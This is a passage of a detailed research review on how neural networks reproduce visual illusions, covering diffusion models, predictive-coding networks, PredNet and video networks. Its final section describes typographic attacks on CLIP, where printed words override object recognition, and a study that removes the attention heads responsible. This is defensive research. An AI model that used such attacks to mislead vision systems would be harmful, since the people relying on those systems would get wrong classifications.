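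The control images on white backgrounds address the objection more directly. The illusion images produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much difference between the boxes as the controls did. For the bottleneck attention layer, however, Ranka and Chopra report an effect size of 0.330 with a confidence interval from −0.004 to 0.727, which just includes zero. They describe this comparison as underpowered. Even a clear result would not resolve the main difficulty, because a white background removes both the illusion and the physical difference between the surroundings.

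Ranka and Chopra also filled whole images with random pixels but kept the boxes in place. At the bottleneck attention layer, d was −0.719, compared with 0.381 for the illusions on the same measure. They subtract the first value from the second and take the excess of 1.100 as evidence that the position and shape of the boxes do not explain the effect. This assumes that box position has the same influence in a colour drawing as in random pixels. If it doesn't, the more important finding is that the boxes alone can produce a d of larger magnitude than the illusions do.

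A better test would use patches whose colours differ physically but look the same to people. A layer that represents apparent colour should respond similarly to these patches, while a layer that only mixes patch and background probably would not.

### The comparison with human brightness

Ranka and Chopra used FLODOG, a computational model of perceived brightness, to check whether the activations follow human perception. FLODOG belongs to the same family as ODOG, the hand-designed model that predicts White's illusion. FLODOG passes a grey image through filters at several orientations and sizes, each of which subtracts a broad average from a narrower one. It then divides each filter's response by the strength of the responses around it, and outputs a predicted brightness for every pixel.

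They compared this map with activations in the church model by Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when two sets of values have the same rank order. For grey simultaneous-contrast figures, ρ reached 0.78 in the decoder's second level at step 50. For the Hermann grid, it reached 0.70 in the third level at step 700.

Neither layer is in the bottleneck, and both figures are the best of many combinations of layer and step. At step 700, noise hides nearly all of the image. FLODOG's filters and many units in any image network respond strongly at edges, so this shared sensitivity could produce a high correlation. Comparing the activations with a simple map of local contrast would show how much FLODOG explains beyond local contrast.

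On the 35 colour illusions, the average correlation was −0.019. Ranka and Chopra attribute this to FLODOG, which processes luminance (physical light intensity) and ignores hue. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the main colour results have not been checked against human perception.

They also varied the strength of two size illusions, Ebbinghaus and Ponzo, in ten steps. At the best layers, the effect followed illusion strength almost perfectly, with ρ of 0.976 and 1.000. Untrained networks reached about 0.95, although the direction varied between copies. A high correlation is expected even without training, because a stronger illusion has more extreme inducing elements, which change the activations in any network.

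### How much comes from denoising

Ranka and Chopra argue that training to denoise produces the effect, whatever the architecture. Their best evidence is a comparison of two transformers trained on ImageNet. The denoiser, DiT-XL/2, peaked at 0.711, and the classifier, ViT-B/16, peaked at 0.288.

Results from untrained networks weaken this argument. Five copies of DiT-XL/2 with random weights gave peaks of 0.741, 0.422, 0.364, 0.130 and 0.098. Ranka and Chopra point out that the trained network's peak is well above the median of these, but one untrained copy matched it. An untrained copy of the church model also passed 0.5 at the bottleneck attention layer, and Ranka and Chopra warn against using that layer to tell trained networks from untrained ones.

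Instead, they point to an attention layer in the church model's decoder, where they measured attention weights, which determine how much each position takes from the others, and found a d of 0.952. Three untrained copies gave −0.305, −0.678 and −0.167, so training reversed the sign, which is the clearest effect of training in the study. With random pixels, the trained network gave only 0.231. But the ordinary activations of the same layer gave at most 0.095, so whether the illusion appears mainly in the bottleneck or the decoder depends on which quantity the researcher measures.

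The gap between denoisers and classifiers also shrinks when the inputs match. The denoisers received noisy images and the classifiers clean ones. When Ranka and Chopra gave both clean images, the church model peaked at 0.473 and ResNet-50 at 0.440. At step 50, the figures were 0.464 and 0.374. The measure may also disadvantage classifiers. It averages over a region, and Jang and Sinha found illusion-like errors in classifiers only when they decoded whole layers.

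### Switching off 140 channels

In the church model, 140 of the 512 channels in the bottleneck's first convolutional block had a d of at least 0.5 in either direction. When Ranka and Chopra set these channels to zero, the difference between the regions, measured in the attention layer that follows, fell by 43.8 percent, with a confidence interval from 23.4 to 180.2 percent. A reduction above 100 percent means that the difference changed sign. They also set one random set of 140 channels at a time to zero, and across 500 such sets the difference fell by an average of 4.7 percent.

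They chose the 140 channels using the same images on which they measured the reduction, which tends to inflate the measured reduction. When they chose channels on 34 images and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this for every image, the median reduction was 21.8 percent, and the difference fell for 32 of the 35 images. When they held out a fifth of the images at a time, the median was 8.7 percent, and one of the five groups showed no reduction. The effect is probably real but much smaller than the headline figure.

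The result doesn't show that the attention layer uses the signal. In networks of this kind, an attention layer usually adds its result to its input, so a difference in one channel passes through unless something cancels it. Channel 311, for example, had the strongest effect of any channel in each of the three layers that Ranka and Chopra chose in advance (d = 1.62, 1.64 and 1.59). Removing such channels just before the attention layer would reduce the difference there even if the layer didn't use them. Measuring only what the attention mechanism adds to its input would help show whether the layer uses the signal or only passes it on.

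### Perceptual phantoms

Ranka and Chopra also used activation patching to see whether the signal affects the picture. They added noise to a control image, replaced the activations of one bottleneck layer with those from the matching illusion, and measured the pixels after denoising. They defined the shift as

shift = (Δ_patched − Δ_clean) / (Δ_illusion − Δ_control)

where each Δ is now the difference in luminance between the two regions in the pixels. They also add a small constant to the denominator. A value of 1 would mean that the patch transferred the whole difference. After one denoising step from step 50, the shift was 0.004 in the church model, and its confidence interval included zero. The result was equally close to zero in the bedroom U-Net, the compressed face U-Net and DiT-XL/2, and also when Ranka and Chopra ran 20 denoising steps.

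They call such a representation a "perceptual phantom". It is active inside the network and affects later layers, but fades before it reaches the generated image. They attribute the fading in U-Nets to the decoder rebuilding the picture mainly from the skip connections, which carry little of the signal.

However, the formula doesn't suit an illusion. The two regions have identical pixels, so Δ_illusion and Δ_control should both be zero except for the background that the boxes include. The denominator then reflects that background rather than the difference people see. The measure also uses luminance, although the stimuli were chosen for their colour.

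A more basic problem is that nothing Ranka and Chopra injected had much effect on the pixels. To check the method, they added a brightness offset of two standard deviations to the activations over one region, and the median pixel shift was 0.002. They accept that a single denoising step doesn't transmit any injected difference into pixels. The single-step test would therefore have given the same result whether or not the illusion signal can influence the picture.

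The noising formula helps to explain this. At step 50, the picture is already almost complete. The estimate of the clean image is (x_t − 0.17 × predicted noise) / 0.985, so changing the predicted noise by 0.1 changes a pixel by only about 0.017 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, identified another obstacle. The usual denoising formula uses the predicted noise twice, once to estimate the clean picture and once to put back the noise for the next step, and a change in the prediction has opposite effects in each. Going from step 150 to step 149, for example, raising the prediction by 1 subtracts 0.461 through the estimated picture and adds 0.457 through the restored noise, so the two effects nearly cancel. They avoided this by changing only the estimate of the clean picture. By editing the bottleneck during the early,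 noisy steps, they could then make a face smile or turn a church into a factory.

Small changes can also add up over many steps without this device. In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) swapped the bottleneck activations of two generated faces at every step. This exchanged features such as gender but left the backgrounds in place. In *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models*, Jeong, Kwon and Uh (2024) transferred content from one image to another through the bottleneck. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) uses the bottleneck to steer artistic style.

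The bottleneck can therefore influence at least the content and style of a picture. The backgrounds in Haas and colleagues' images stayed the same, which fits Ranka and Chopra's account of the skip connections. The apparent colour of a small patch may well have no route from the bottleneck to the pixels. Establishing this would require injecting a signal at every step, after first testing the method with a signal known to work.

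Ranka and Chopra also offer evidence from two experiments that didn't move activations between images. In the first, they amplified the sensitive channels in the illusion images by up to three times, which had no consistent effect on the pixels. In the second, they rebuilt the illusion images with the attention layer's 140 most sensitive channels switched off. At steps 50 and 150, this disturbed the picture 14 and 9 percent less than switching off random channels did. But one layer earlier, switching off the 140 most sensitive channels disturbed it 18 and 21 percent more than switching off random ones.

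Switching off the channels with a positive d in the attention layer disturbed the picture 57 to 61 percent less than the random baseline. Ranka and Chopra use the same baseline for this subset as for the full 140 channels. In the neighbouring layer, the positive subset has 56 channels, or 40 percent of 140. If the subset is about the same size in the attention layer, we would expect a disturbance about 60 percent smaller simply because fewer channels were switched off.

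Ranka and Chopra's account of DiT-XL/2 has a different weakness. When they injected activations at block 26, block 27's activations changed sharply but the pixels did not change, which they attribute to self-correction inside block 27. But the pixels also did not change when they injected into blocks 22 to 27 together, and block 27 is the last, so no later block could have corrected the injected activations. If the injection replaced every token, the network's output must have been the noise prediction for the illusion image, so the null result is better evidence about the pixel measure than about the network.

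### Colour shifts along the denoising path

Gomez-Villa and colleagues moved images partway towards noise using DDIM inversion, which runs a deterministic form of the denoising process backwards. It uses the noising formula above, but with the network's prediction in place of the random noise. After a few steps, they converted the result back into an ordinary picture and measured the average colour of each target region.

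In Stable Diffusion, two equal grey squares on black and white backgrounds gradually became unequal, with the square on white becoming darker, as people see it. On GVIL's colour illusions, the source of Ranka and Chopra's stimuli, the shift had the expected direction in 96.7 percent of cases after ten steps. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which compresses and restores images without any diffusion, produced the expected shift in 21.3 percent. On IllusionVQA, another collection, the figures were 90.4 percent with diffusion and 4.7 percent for the autoencoder.

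Their test on the BRI3L brightness illusions provides weaker evidence than the grey squares and the colour collections, because those allow comparison between regions. The BRI3L test counts a region as correct if it becomes sufficiently darker than in the original, so a process that darkened the whole picture would also pass. The score at a medium threshold was 98.85 percent.

Gomez-Villa and colleagues attribute the shifts to the statistics of natural images. A diffusion model learns to turn photographs into something close to pure random noise. Illusions are unlike photographs, so the model converts them with systematic errors, and they propose that human vision makes similar errors for a similar reason. Ranka and Chopra doubt this explanation and think the shifts probably arise because noise destroys the surroundings faster than the target.

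Under the formula, random noise averages out over a patch, so ordinary noising would leave two equal patches equal on average. An unequal shift during inversion must therefore come from the network's prediction or from the conversion back into pixels. The supplement to *The Art of Deception* (2025) shows the same effect for the grey squares in DeepFloyd, a diffusion model that works directly on pixels and needs no conversion. In that model at least, the network's output differs for the two squares. The surroundings may still fade faster than the target, as Ranka and Chopra suggest, but that would describe how the error arises in the output.

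Gomez-Villa and colleagues also used the shifts to create new illusions. They adjusted DeepFloyd's intermediate images as it generated a picture, so that two equal targets would shift apart. Fifteen people judged 40 such pictures and 40 made without the adjustment. They called the targets different in 64 percent of cases with the adjustment and 13 percent without. This links the shifts to human perception, although any method that gives two targets contrasting surroundings might have a similar effect. The inversion method also gradually destroys the picture, so small targets disappear before anyone can measure them.

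The two studies are compatible if the shift reaches the output by a route other than the bottleneck. Gomez-Villa and colleagues measured the effect of the whole network, whereas Ranka and Chopra replaced one layer at a time and left the skip connections of their U-Nets intact. Local filters in the encoder could produce contrast, as the few layers of the small restoration networks do, and send it across those connections. A researcher could test this by repeating the inversion with the bottleneck activations replaced by those from a control image. If the two patches still drifted apart, the shift would come from the skip connections, but if the drift shrank, the bottleneck signal would influence the picture.

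## Illusory contours and motion in networks with feedback or prediction

In the Kanizsa square, four black discs mark the corners of an empty region, each missing the quarter that faces inwards. People see a square with sharp edges, although nothing on the page separates its inside from the background, and the inside looks brighter. A small filter placed halfway along one of these edges receives only uniform white, so the local filtering behind several brightness illusions can't produce the edge there. Information from the discs has to reach that point some other way.

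A network could represent an illusory contour in a single forward pass, using deeper units that cover more than one disc. It could also use feedback, in which later layers send a prediction back and earlier layers adjust their activations to fit it. Timing in the brain favours feedback. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Cortical Micro-circuits* summarises measurements by Lee and Nguyen, who found responses to illusory contours after about 70 milliseconds in V2, the second area of the visual cortex, but only after about 100 milliseconds in V1, the area before it.

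When an error arises through feedback, the prior acts within perception, because the expectation changes the early representation before the network gives any answer. Finding the error's origin then requires checking time steps as well as layers, since the same layer can represent the stimulus accurately on the first pass and wrongly ten steps later.

### The dispute over single-pass networks

In 2018, Baker and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early CNN without feedback, to tell fat squares from thin ones, using both real and Kanizsa-style figures. The network learned the task, but the pixels along the illusory edges had no detectable influence on its answers, although they affect people's answers. *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure* (2019) instead compared activations inside a CNN, and found that the activations for illusory shapes were more similar to those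 for real shapes than to those for disordered fragments.

Pang, Biggs O'May and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive coding feedback results in perceived illusory contours*, object that this similarity may come from the corners. Each inward-facing disc has a right-angled corner where a real square would have one, so a layer that detects only corners would respond similarly to both figures without representing any edge between the corners.

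### Predictive-coding feedback step by step

Predictive coding is a theory of the brain in which each stage predicts the activity of the stage below, and the prediction errors correct the activity. Pang and colleagues built this mechanism into a small network with three encoding layers and three decoding layers. The decoding layers predict each layer's activations from those of the layer above.

The network first processes the image in an ordinary forward pass. Then it updates each layer repeatedly while the image stays the same. In simplified notation, the new activation of a layer is

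e_new = βF + λP + (1 − β − λ)e − αG

- **βF** is the forward signal from the layer below.
- **λP** is the feedback, where P is the prediction from the layer above.
- **(1 − β − λ)e** retains part of the layer's current activation e.
- **αG** is a correction in the other direction. G shows how changing e would change the error in predicting the layer below, and subtracting it reduces that error.

The usual settings were β = 0.2, λ = 0.1 and α = 0.1. The third layer receives no feedback because there is no layer above it.

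This example omits the last term and follows a unit that detects an edge in the gap between two discs. The image has no edge there, so F = 0 and the unit's activation starts at 0. If the layer above keeps predicting an edge with strength 0.5, the activation is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 after one step and 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.085 after two, and it levels off at about 0.17. With λ = 0, it stays at 0.

The final value is an average of the input F and the prediction P, with F weighted twice as heavily. The Bayesian model of motion combines measurement and prior in a similar way. But this network takes several steps to arrive at the average, so a researcher can record the layer before and after the prediction reaches it.

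### Switching the feedback off

Pang and colleagues trained their network to reconstruct small natural photographs, then to distinguish real squares from sets of four cut discs pointing in random directions. The test used two arrangements that never appeared in training. All four discs faced inwards in the illusion and outwards in the control. The table shows the average probability that the networks assigned to "square".

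| Network | Real square | Discs facing inwards | Discs facing outwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three networks without feedback | 0.999 | 0.002 to 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Feedback network, first pass | 0.981 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Feedback network, after 100 steps | 1.000 | 0.478 | 0.201 |

Feedback also raised the probability for the control, in which people see no square, so only the difference of about 0.28 is specific to the illusion. The near-zero values without feedback don't rule out the illusion in those networks, because training taught every network to reject pictures containing cut discs, and a person who sees the illusory square would also agree that no real square is present.

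The reconstructed images provide a better test. At the middle of each side of the expected square, the researchers compared two pixels just inside with two just outside. After feedback, the inside pixels were brighter than the outside ones when the discs were dark and darker when the discs were light, matching what people report seeing. The difference was about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, five to ten times the value for the control figures. A real square would give a difference of 0.3 to 0.6.

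Setting λ to 0 removed the effect completely, whether after training or from the start of training. Setting α to 0 increased the brightness difference, and raising α reduced it. Feedback (λ) therefore adds the contour here, and the other predictive coding correction (α) partly removes it because the contour doesn't match the image. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a network with α = 0 is essentially an ordinary feedback network, so the illusion may not depend on predictive coding in particular.

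This is a real intervention, but a blurred reconstruction could produce a similar brightness difference without any contour. At the middle of the square's top side, the pixels just outside the square are at the same height as the dark upper parts of two discs, while those just inside are at the same height as the missing quarters. Blur would therefore darken the outside more than the inside. When the missing quarters face outwards, there are dark parts at both heights, so blur would affect both sets of pixels equally. Predictions from deeper, coarser layers may well be blurred, and switching off feedback would remove that blur too.

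Networks that had feedback but were trained only on squares and discs, not photographs, responded similarly to the inward and outward figures, which counts against this explanation. But these networks may simply have learned to reconstruct discs more sharply. Applying the same brightness measure to blurred copies of the figures would show how much of the 0.02 could be due to blur.

Pang and colleagues also added feedback to an 11-layer version of VGG trained only on photographs, choosing settings that had strengthened the illusion in the small network. The brightness difference appeared there too, then faded after some steps. In both networks they switched off feedback everywhere at once, so the experiments don't show which layer's prediction matters. Blocking feedback into only the first layer of the small network, and then into only the second, would narrow this down.

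### Recognition run as generation

A network may not need specially trained feedback connections to produce such contours. When researchers train a classifier, they calculate how each activation contributed to the error in the answer and pass this information backwards to adjust the weights. Toosi and Miller (2024), in *Generative perceptual inference in deep neural network models of object recognition*, reuse the backward calculation after training. They leave the weights alone and change the activations in the early layers:

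x_new = x + α · e

Here x is the current activation, e is the error signal sent back from later layers, and α is the step size. The update repeats until the activations settle. The error can be the difference from a chosen answer in the last layer or from the network's original response to the image.

Toosi and Miller used a ResNet50 that other researchers had trained to classify photographs robustly, meaning that it should give the same answer when an image is changed slightly to mislead it. The network had not been trained on illusions. Given a Kanizsa square, the procedure produced edge-like patterns around the area of the perceived square. Toosi and Miller show these patterns after 20 and 40 repetitions.

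They also used Rubin's vase, which people see either as a vase or as two faces in profile. The network trained on objects developed vase-like patterns, and a network of the same design trained on faces developed face-like ones. This comes close to the retraining test for a learned prior.

In *Illusions as features* (2024), Toosi and Miller explain the result by arguing that the returned errors approximate the gradient of log p(x|y). Here p(x|y) is the probability of image x among images of category y, so each step makes the representation more typical of that category. A recognition network would then contain an implicit generator of images, and they conclude that illusions are "not errors" but a by-product of efficient vision. A later preprint, *Generative inference unifies feedback processing for learning and perception*, makes the more cautious mathematical claim that, under certain assumptions,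 the gradients point in directions informative about the distribution of images.

The evidence for contours in the 2024 conference paper consists of example pictures. The paper does not measure the contours' strength or include a figure with the discs turned outwards, so some of the edge-like patterns might appear around any four dark shapes. The researchers also added the loop to ResNet50, which normally classifies an image in one forward pass. The experiment therefore shows that the weights hold information from which contours can develop, but not whether the network uses that information when it classifies an image.

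### Contours in early layers without feedback

Kobayashi and Nishida (2026), in *Visualizing Illusory Contours Perceived by Deep Neural Networks*, looked for contours in the ordinary activations of recognition networks. They recorded a layer's response to an illusory figure and adjusted a second image until it produced the same response, while constraining the pixels where the figure's discs were. Illusory shapes appeared in images matched to the early layers of several CNNs, but not with untrained networks or control figures.

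These controls make it likely that training on photographs contributes to the shapes. But if the constraint only preserved the discs, the original figure, with its empty centre, would already match the layer's response perfectly. A shape in the reconstruction would then mean that the layer barely distinguishes the empty figure from one with a faint surface. That is a reasonable definition of an illusion, but the reconstruction also depends on where the adjustment starts and when it stops. Comparing how strongly the layer responds to the figure with and without the surface would help separate these factors.

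*A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration* (Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, 2025) also argues against a general need for feedback. CNNs with no feedback or sideways connections learned to link separate edge fragments into one curve in a human-like way after further training on contour detection, provided that units covered gradually larger areas from layer to layer and the training favoured gentle curves. The result shows that a single pass can combine distant edges, although linking visible fragments is easier than filling an empty gap, because the fragments provide local evidence along the path. Feedback causes the illusory square in Pang and colleagues' small network, but a deeper network might produce one without it.

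### PredNet and the rotating snakes

The rotating snakes illusion, designed by Akiyoshi Kitaoka, is a still picture in which rings of black, blue, white and yellow elements seem to turn, most strongly when the viewer looks slightly away. *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction* (Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues, 2018) tested the illusion on PredNet, a network that learns to predict the next frame of a video.

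PredNet has four layers, and each one repeats the same cycle for every frame:

1. Units with a memory of earlier frames combine their past state, recent errors and a signal from the layer above.
2. From this combination, the layer predicts its next input.
3. When the input arrives, the layer subtracts the prediction from it.
4. The layer above receives only the remaining error, and the cycle begins again.

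Watanabe and colleagues trained PredNet on about 530,000 video frames from cameras that visitors to Disney World wore on their caps. They then gave it 20 copies of a still picture and had it predict the next frames, using each prediction as input for the one after. They used an optical-flow program, which estimates how far each part of a picture has shifted, to compare successive predictions.

For the snakes, the predicted frames rotated in the direction people see. They did not rotate for a control picture with the same shapes and colours in a different order. In a picture with four rings, the clockwise and anticlockwise rings turned in their correct directions simultaneously. The average shift was about 0.08 pixels per frame, compared with 0.01 for the control. The rotation appeared only after about 400,000 training frames, although the network could predict the rotation of a real propeller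 after 40,000.

*Motion Illusions Generated Using Predictive Neural Networks Also Fool Humans* (2021) proposes that the network learns to predict movement from patterns that usually precede it in ordinary video, and that a still picture with those patterns triggers the same prediction. On this account, the error comes from a prior within perception, learned from the camera wearers' own movements.

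### Ten retrained copies

PredNet's result depended heavily on its random starting weights. Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023), in *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*, reproduced the rotation in a trained network that Watanabe's group had shared. They also trained ten new copies on the same video. Four predicted rotation in the direction people see, one predicted the opposite direction, and five predicted weak motion or no motion resembling rotation. If both directions were equally likely, at least four of the five networks that predicted rotation would still match people about 19 percent of the time.

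People still see the rotating snakes illusion in greyscale, but neither the original network nor any of its ten copies predicted rotation for the greyscale version. Ten more networks trained on greyscale video didn't either. For the Fraser-Wilcox pattern, a related illusion, four of the colour-trained copies predicted clockwise rotation and four predicted anticlockwise rotation. Predictive coding alone therefore does not reliably produce the human illusion, and PredNet's colour-dependent error probably has a different cause from the human error.

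Kirubeswaran and Storrs also tested whether PredNet has differences in response timing, a possible cause of the illusion. Neurons in the monkey visual cortex respond sooner to some elements of the snakes than to others, depending on contrast, and these delays could produce signals like those from a moving object. The researchers recorded PredNet's first layer as single bars suddenly appeared. Its prediction and error units responded immediately to every bar. Their later responses differed between blue and white bars, so a subtler difference in timing remains possible. The recordings were averaged over the whole image, which could also hide local differences.

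The layer that produces PredNet's illusory rotation is therefore unknown. Watanabe and colleagues displayed the activations of two units out of 181, and neither study disabled any connections. To test whether the error needs feedback or only the memory within a single layer, researchers could take a copy of PredNet that predicts rotation and remove the signals that each layer receives from the one above.

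### False motion in ordinary pictures

To show that a network reproduces motion illusions, a test must also show that it doesn't predict motion in every still picture. *Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images* (Kobayashi, Kitaoka and colleagues, 2022) compares one trained PredNet's output for 1,500 still images, divided equally among motion illusions, two groups of paintings and two groups of photographs. One optical-flow program measured an average shift of 0.71 for the illusions and between 0.035 and 0.052 for the other groups. Another measured 0.64 for the illusions and 0.24 for modern paintings, so the size of the gap depends partly on the program. The test also lacked a large group of repetitive, high-contrast patterns that don't appear to move, so it can't rule out that the network is responding to the general style of illusion designs.

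PredNet occasionally predicted strong motion in parts of ordinary pictures, such as a section of a building and some painted columns. Kobayashi and colleagues cut out these two fragments, repeated each 20 times around a ring, and showed the rings to five people, two of whom were authors. All five saw both rings rotate, at apparent speeds between 0.18 and 0.96 degrees per second, and agreed on the directions.

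PredNet helped to find new illusions, but its predictions poorly matched what people saw in them. People saw the building ring turn in the direction predicted from the photograph and the column ring turn in the opposite direction. PredNet predicted no consistent rotation in either finished ring. It predicted motion in the isolated fragments, where people saw none, but did not combine the repeated fragments into a rotation as people did. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the network integrates information poorly across the whole image.

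### Colours from a spinning disc

Benham's top is a disc with black arcs on white that seems to show faint colours when it spins. Nautilus' *AI Can See Optical Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment at Japan's National Institute for Basic Biology in which a next-frame prediction network, trained on first-person video, produced faint colours when given images of the spinning disc. Moving the arcs or reversing the spin changed the colours as it does for people.

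The colours depend on the arcs and the direction of spin, as expected of a stimulus-driven error. The researchers attribute the colours to training, in which fast-moving objects have a large influence on what the network learns because they are hard to predict. Nautilus presents the result as support for the theory that feedback in the visual cortex causes the colours, but the article describes no experiment with the feedback removed. A network could also produce colours if it predicted the red, green and blue channels with slightly different delays, since black and white edges would then separate into coloured fringes. Recording the three channels as the disc turns would test this.

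### Mechanisms that don't predict frames

The rotating snakes illusion also has explanations that involve no prediction. *The Rotating Snakes Illusion Is a Straightforward Consequence of Nonlinearity* (Bach and Atala-Gérard, 2020) models it with standard motion detectors, which compare the signal at one point with a slightly later signal at a neighbouring point. The model caps each detector's response before adding the responses up. Suppose a small eye movement gives four detectors the values +6, −2, −2 and −2. The sum is zero, which indicates no motion. If responses are capped at 4, the first value becomes +4, and the sum of −2 indicates motion. The model has no free parameters, and it also predicts the weak reversed illusion that people see with certain greys.

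Cheng, Rosario and colleagues (2026), in *Neural networks reveal candidate computational mechanisms underlying anomalous motion illusions*, compared ten motion-estimating models under simulated viewing conditions, including a still image, a sudden appearance, and small and large eye movements. A biologically inspired network called Dual came closest to human perception of the Rotating Snakes illusion, but matched it only partially. It responded most strongly to image shifts like those caused by the eye's tiny involuntary movements.

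Ablating parts of Dual showed that detectors of moving brightness (first-order motion) could not reproduce the rotation on their own. Adding higher-order motion, such as the movement of a texture, brought the result closer to the expected rotation. Recurrence, in which units reprocess their own earlier results, was essential for joining the local signals into one rotating pattern. For the Ouchi illusion, in which a patterned disc seems to slide over its background, models based on first-order motion were enough. No model did well on a third type of illusion, central drift.

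Cheng and colleagues' finding seems to contradict Bach and Atala-Gérard's model, which uses only simple detectors, but the two may describe different parts of the effect. Adding up detector outputs can show that local signals favour one direction, while Cheng and colleagues asked whether a network produces a coherent map of rotation. An ablation shows what Dual needs, but another network might combine the same signals in a single pass. It would be useful to test both models on the greyscale snakes and on the combinations of grey that reverse the illusion, because human results already exist for comparison.

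### A drifting patch whose path stays physical

In the double-drift illusion, a small striped patch moves across the screen while its stripes drift at right angles to its path. Seen from the corner of the eye, the patch appears to move in a direction between the two. In computational models, the illusion is a reasonable inference from uncertain signals. Position is hard to judge in peripheral vision, so the motion of the stripes influences the estimate of where the patch is going.

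Maechler and Soni (2025), in *Video DNNs do not see motion illusions*, tested whether video networks make the same error. They used RSA with two predicted distance tables, one based on the physical path and the other on the perceived path. A simplified version needs only three videos. Video A shows the illusion, in which a patch moves straight up but seems to move along a slanted path. Video B shows a patch moving straight up without the illusion, and video C shows one physically moving along the slanted path.

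| Pair | Distance by physical path | Distance by perceived path |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 1 |
| A and C | 1 | 0 |
| B and C | 1 | 1 |

In people, early visual areas represent the physical path, and the perceived path emerges at later stages. A human-like network's representations should therefore match the physical path in early layers and the perceived path in late ones. Maechler and Soni found instead that, in every network they tested, the representations matched the physical path better than the perceived one at all depths. The layers did correlate moderately to highly with brain recordings from several visual areas, including V1 and the motion area MT, but not with recordings from the later motion area MST.

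The networks process the whole frame sharply, whereas the illusion depends on peripheral vision. Maechler and Soni simulated peripheral vision by blurring each frame according to distance from a fixation point 8 degrees away from the patch. The results did not change, but blur may be a poor substitute for positional uncertainty. A blurred patch still has an exact centre, which a network can locate, and blurring weakens the stripes whose motion causes the illusion. Random jitter in the patch's position would make the position signal less reliable without affecting the stripes as much.

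The published evidence is a short conference abstract that shows layer-by-layer results for one example network, a small Video Swin Transformer. This network was trained to classify human actions and restricts attention to local regions of the video. The abstract gives no numerical results for the comparison and leaves further networks and illusions to the accompanying poster. Its title is broader than this evidence. The action classifier's failure also doesn't contradict the PredNet results, because PredNet was trained on a different task and tested on a different illusion.

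Maechler and Soni argue that a negative RSA result is more useful than a positive one, because systems with the same mechanism should have similar tables, but systems with similar tables may still work differently. This assumes that large differences in position and texture don't hide a small signal for the perceived path, the way a difference in background can hide a brightness illusion. A linear probe trained on the paths of ordinary patches and applied to the double-drift videos would be more sensitive, because it could detect a slant in the estimated path even if the overall distances still followed the physical path.

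## Written words that override objects in CLIP

CLIP can classify an apple as an iPod when a paper label on it reads "iPod". Researchers call such a label a typographic attack. People don't make this mistake, so it isn't an illusion in the human sense. But it is one of the few perceptual errors in a large network that researchers have traced to specific components and greatly reduced by switching them off.

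### Neurons that respond to pictures and words

To classify an image, CLIP compares the image's vector with the vectors of captions such as "a photo of an apple" and picks the closest. CLIP also learned to read from training on captioned images. According to the contributor notes in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed this and proposed testing the model with misleading text.

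Goh and colleagues' main finding was that CLIP contains multimodal neurons, which respond to one concept in several forms. One responds to pictures of Spider-Man and to the word "spider", and another to piggy banks and dollar signs. The Decoder reports that several dollar signs in a picture of a poodle activated the second neuron, and that CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank.

A neuron that responds to both the written and pictured forms of a concept shows that the network has combined them by that point, but not which components brought information about the word there. The 2021 experiments used a convolutional version of CLIP. In a vision transformer, attention heads move information between tokens, so researchers can look for the heads that move information about the word.

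### Where the word becomes readable

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) studied five vision transformers from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. Each has an extra token, called the class token, that doesn't correspond to any part of the image and collects information from the other tokens. CLIP compares this token's final vector with the captions.

The researchers printed the name of a wrong category at a random place on each photograph in ImageNet-100, a dataset with 100 categories. They trained two linear probes on the class token at every layer, one to identify the pictured object and one to identify the printed word. Accuracy for the object rose gradually with depth. Accuracy for the word stayed low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half of the network, and exceeded 99 percent in the last layer of every model.

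They also probed the class token before and after each part of a layer. Attention raised the accuracy of both probes, while the part that processes each token separately tended to lower it. They therefore searched for the cause among the attention heads. However, the probes detect the word only once it reaches the class token, and the tokens that cover the printed letters may represent it several layers earlier.

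### Scoring the attention heads

To find heads that attend to text, Hufe and colleagues added words at the bottom centre of 10,000 photographs. For each head, they measured how the class token's attention was distributed and calculated a score:

T = sum over all images of (attention to tokens with text / attention to all image tokens)

The score leaves out the class token's attention to itself. If a head gives 0.6 of that token's attention to itself, 0.3 to the text and 0.1 to the rest of the image, the image adds 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 to the score.

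In ViT-B, the smallest model, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all of them in the second half of the network. The word probe's accuracy began to rise only after the first layer containing one of these heads.

Because the text was always in the same place, a head that always attends to the bottom of the image would also score highly. The researchers therefore tested the highest-scoring head in ViT-B, head 5 in layer 6, on photographs with and without words added at random places. Its total attention to the image was higher when a word was present. The photographs without added words split into a low-attention group and a high-attention group, and those in the high-attention group contained watermarks or other incidental text. When an image has no text, the class token mostly attends to itself in this head, so the head adds little information from the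 image. A general preference for the bottom of the image is therefore unlikely to explain this head's score, but it could still explain the scores of the others.

### Switching the heads off

Hufe and colleagues then went through the heads in order of score. They kept a head in the set if switching it off raised accuracy on the labelled photographs, and skipped it otherwise. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary photographs would have fallen by a percentage point, or after ten skips in a row. They switched off a head by setting its contribution to the class token to zero and leaving its contributions to the image tokens unchanged.

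The table shows percent accuracy at naming the pictured object. For the blurred-words column, the researchers left the network intact and used a text detector to find and blur the words.

| Model | Heads switched off | Labelled, before and after | Labelled, words blurred | Ordinary, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 46.94; 66.84 | 68.52 | 74.36; 75.00 |
| ViT-L | 29 | 51.90; 72.22 | 75.12 | 79.76; 79.52 |
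| ViT-H | 24 | 54.08; 75.34 | 79.98 | 83.74; 83.40 |
| ViT-G | 29 | 46.70; 68.76 | 79.56 | 83.24; 82.58 |
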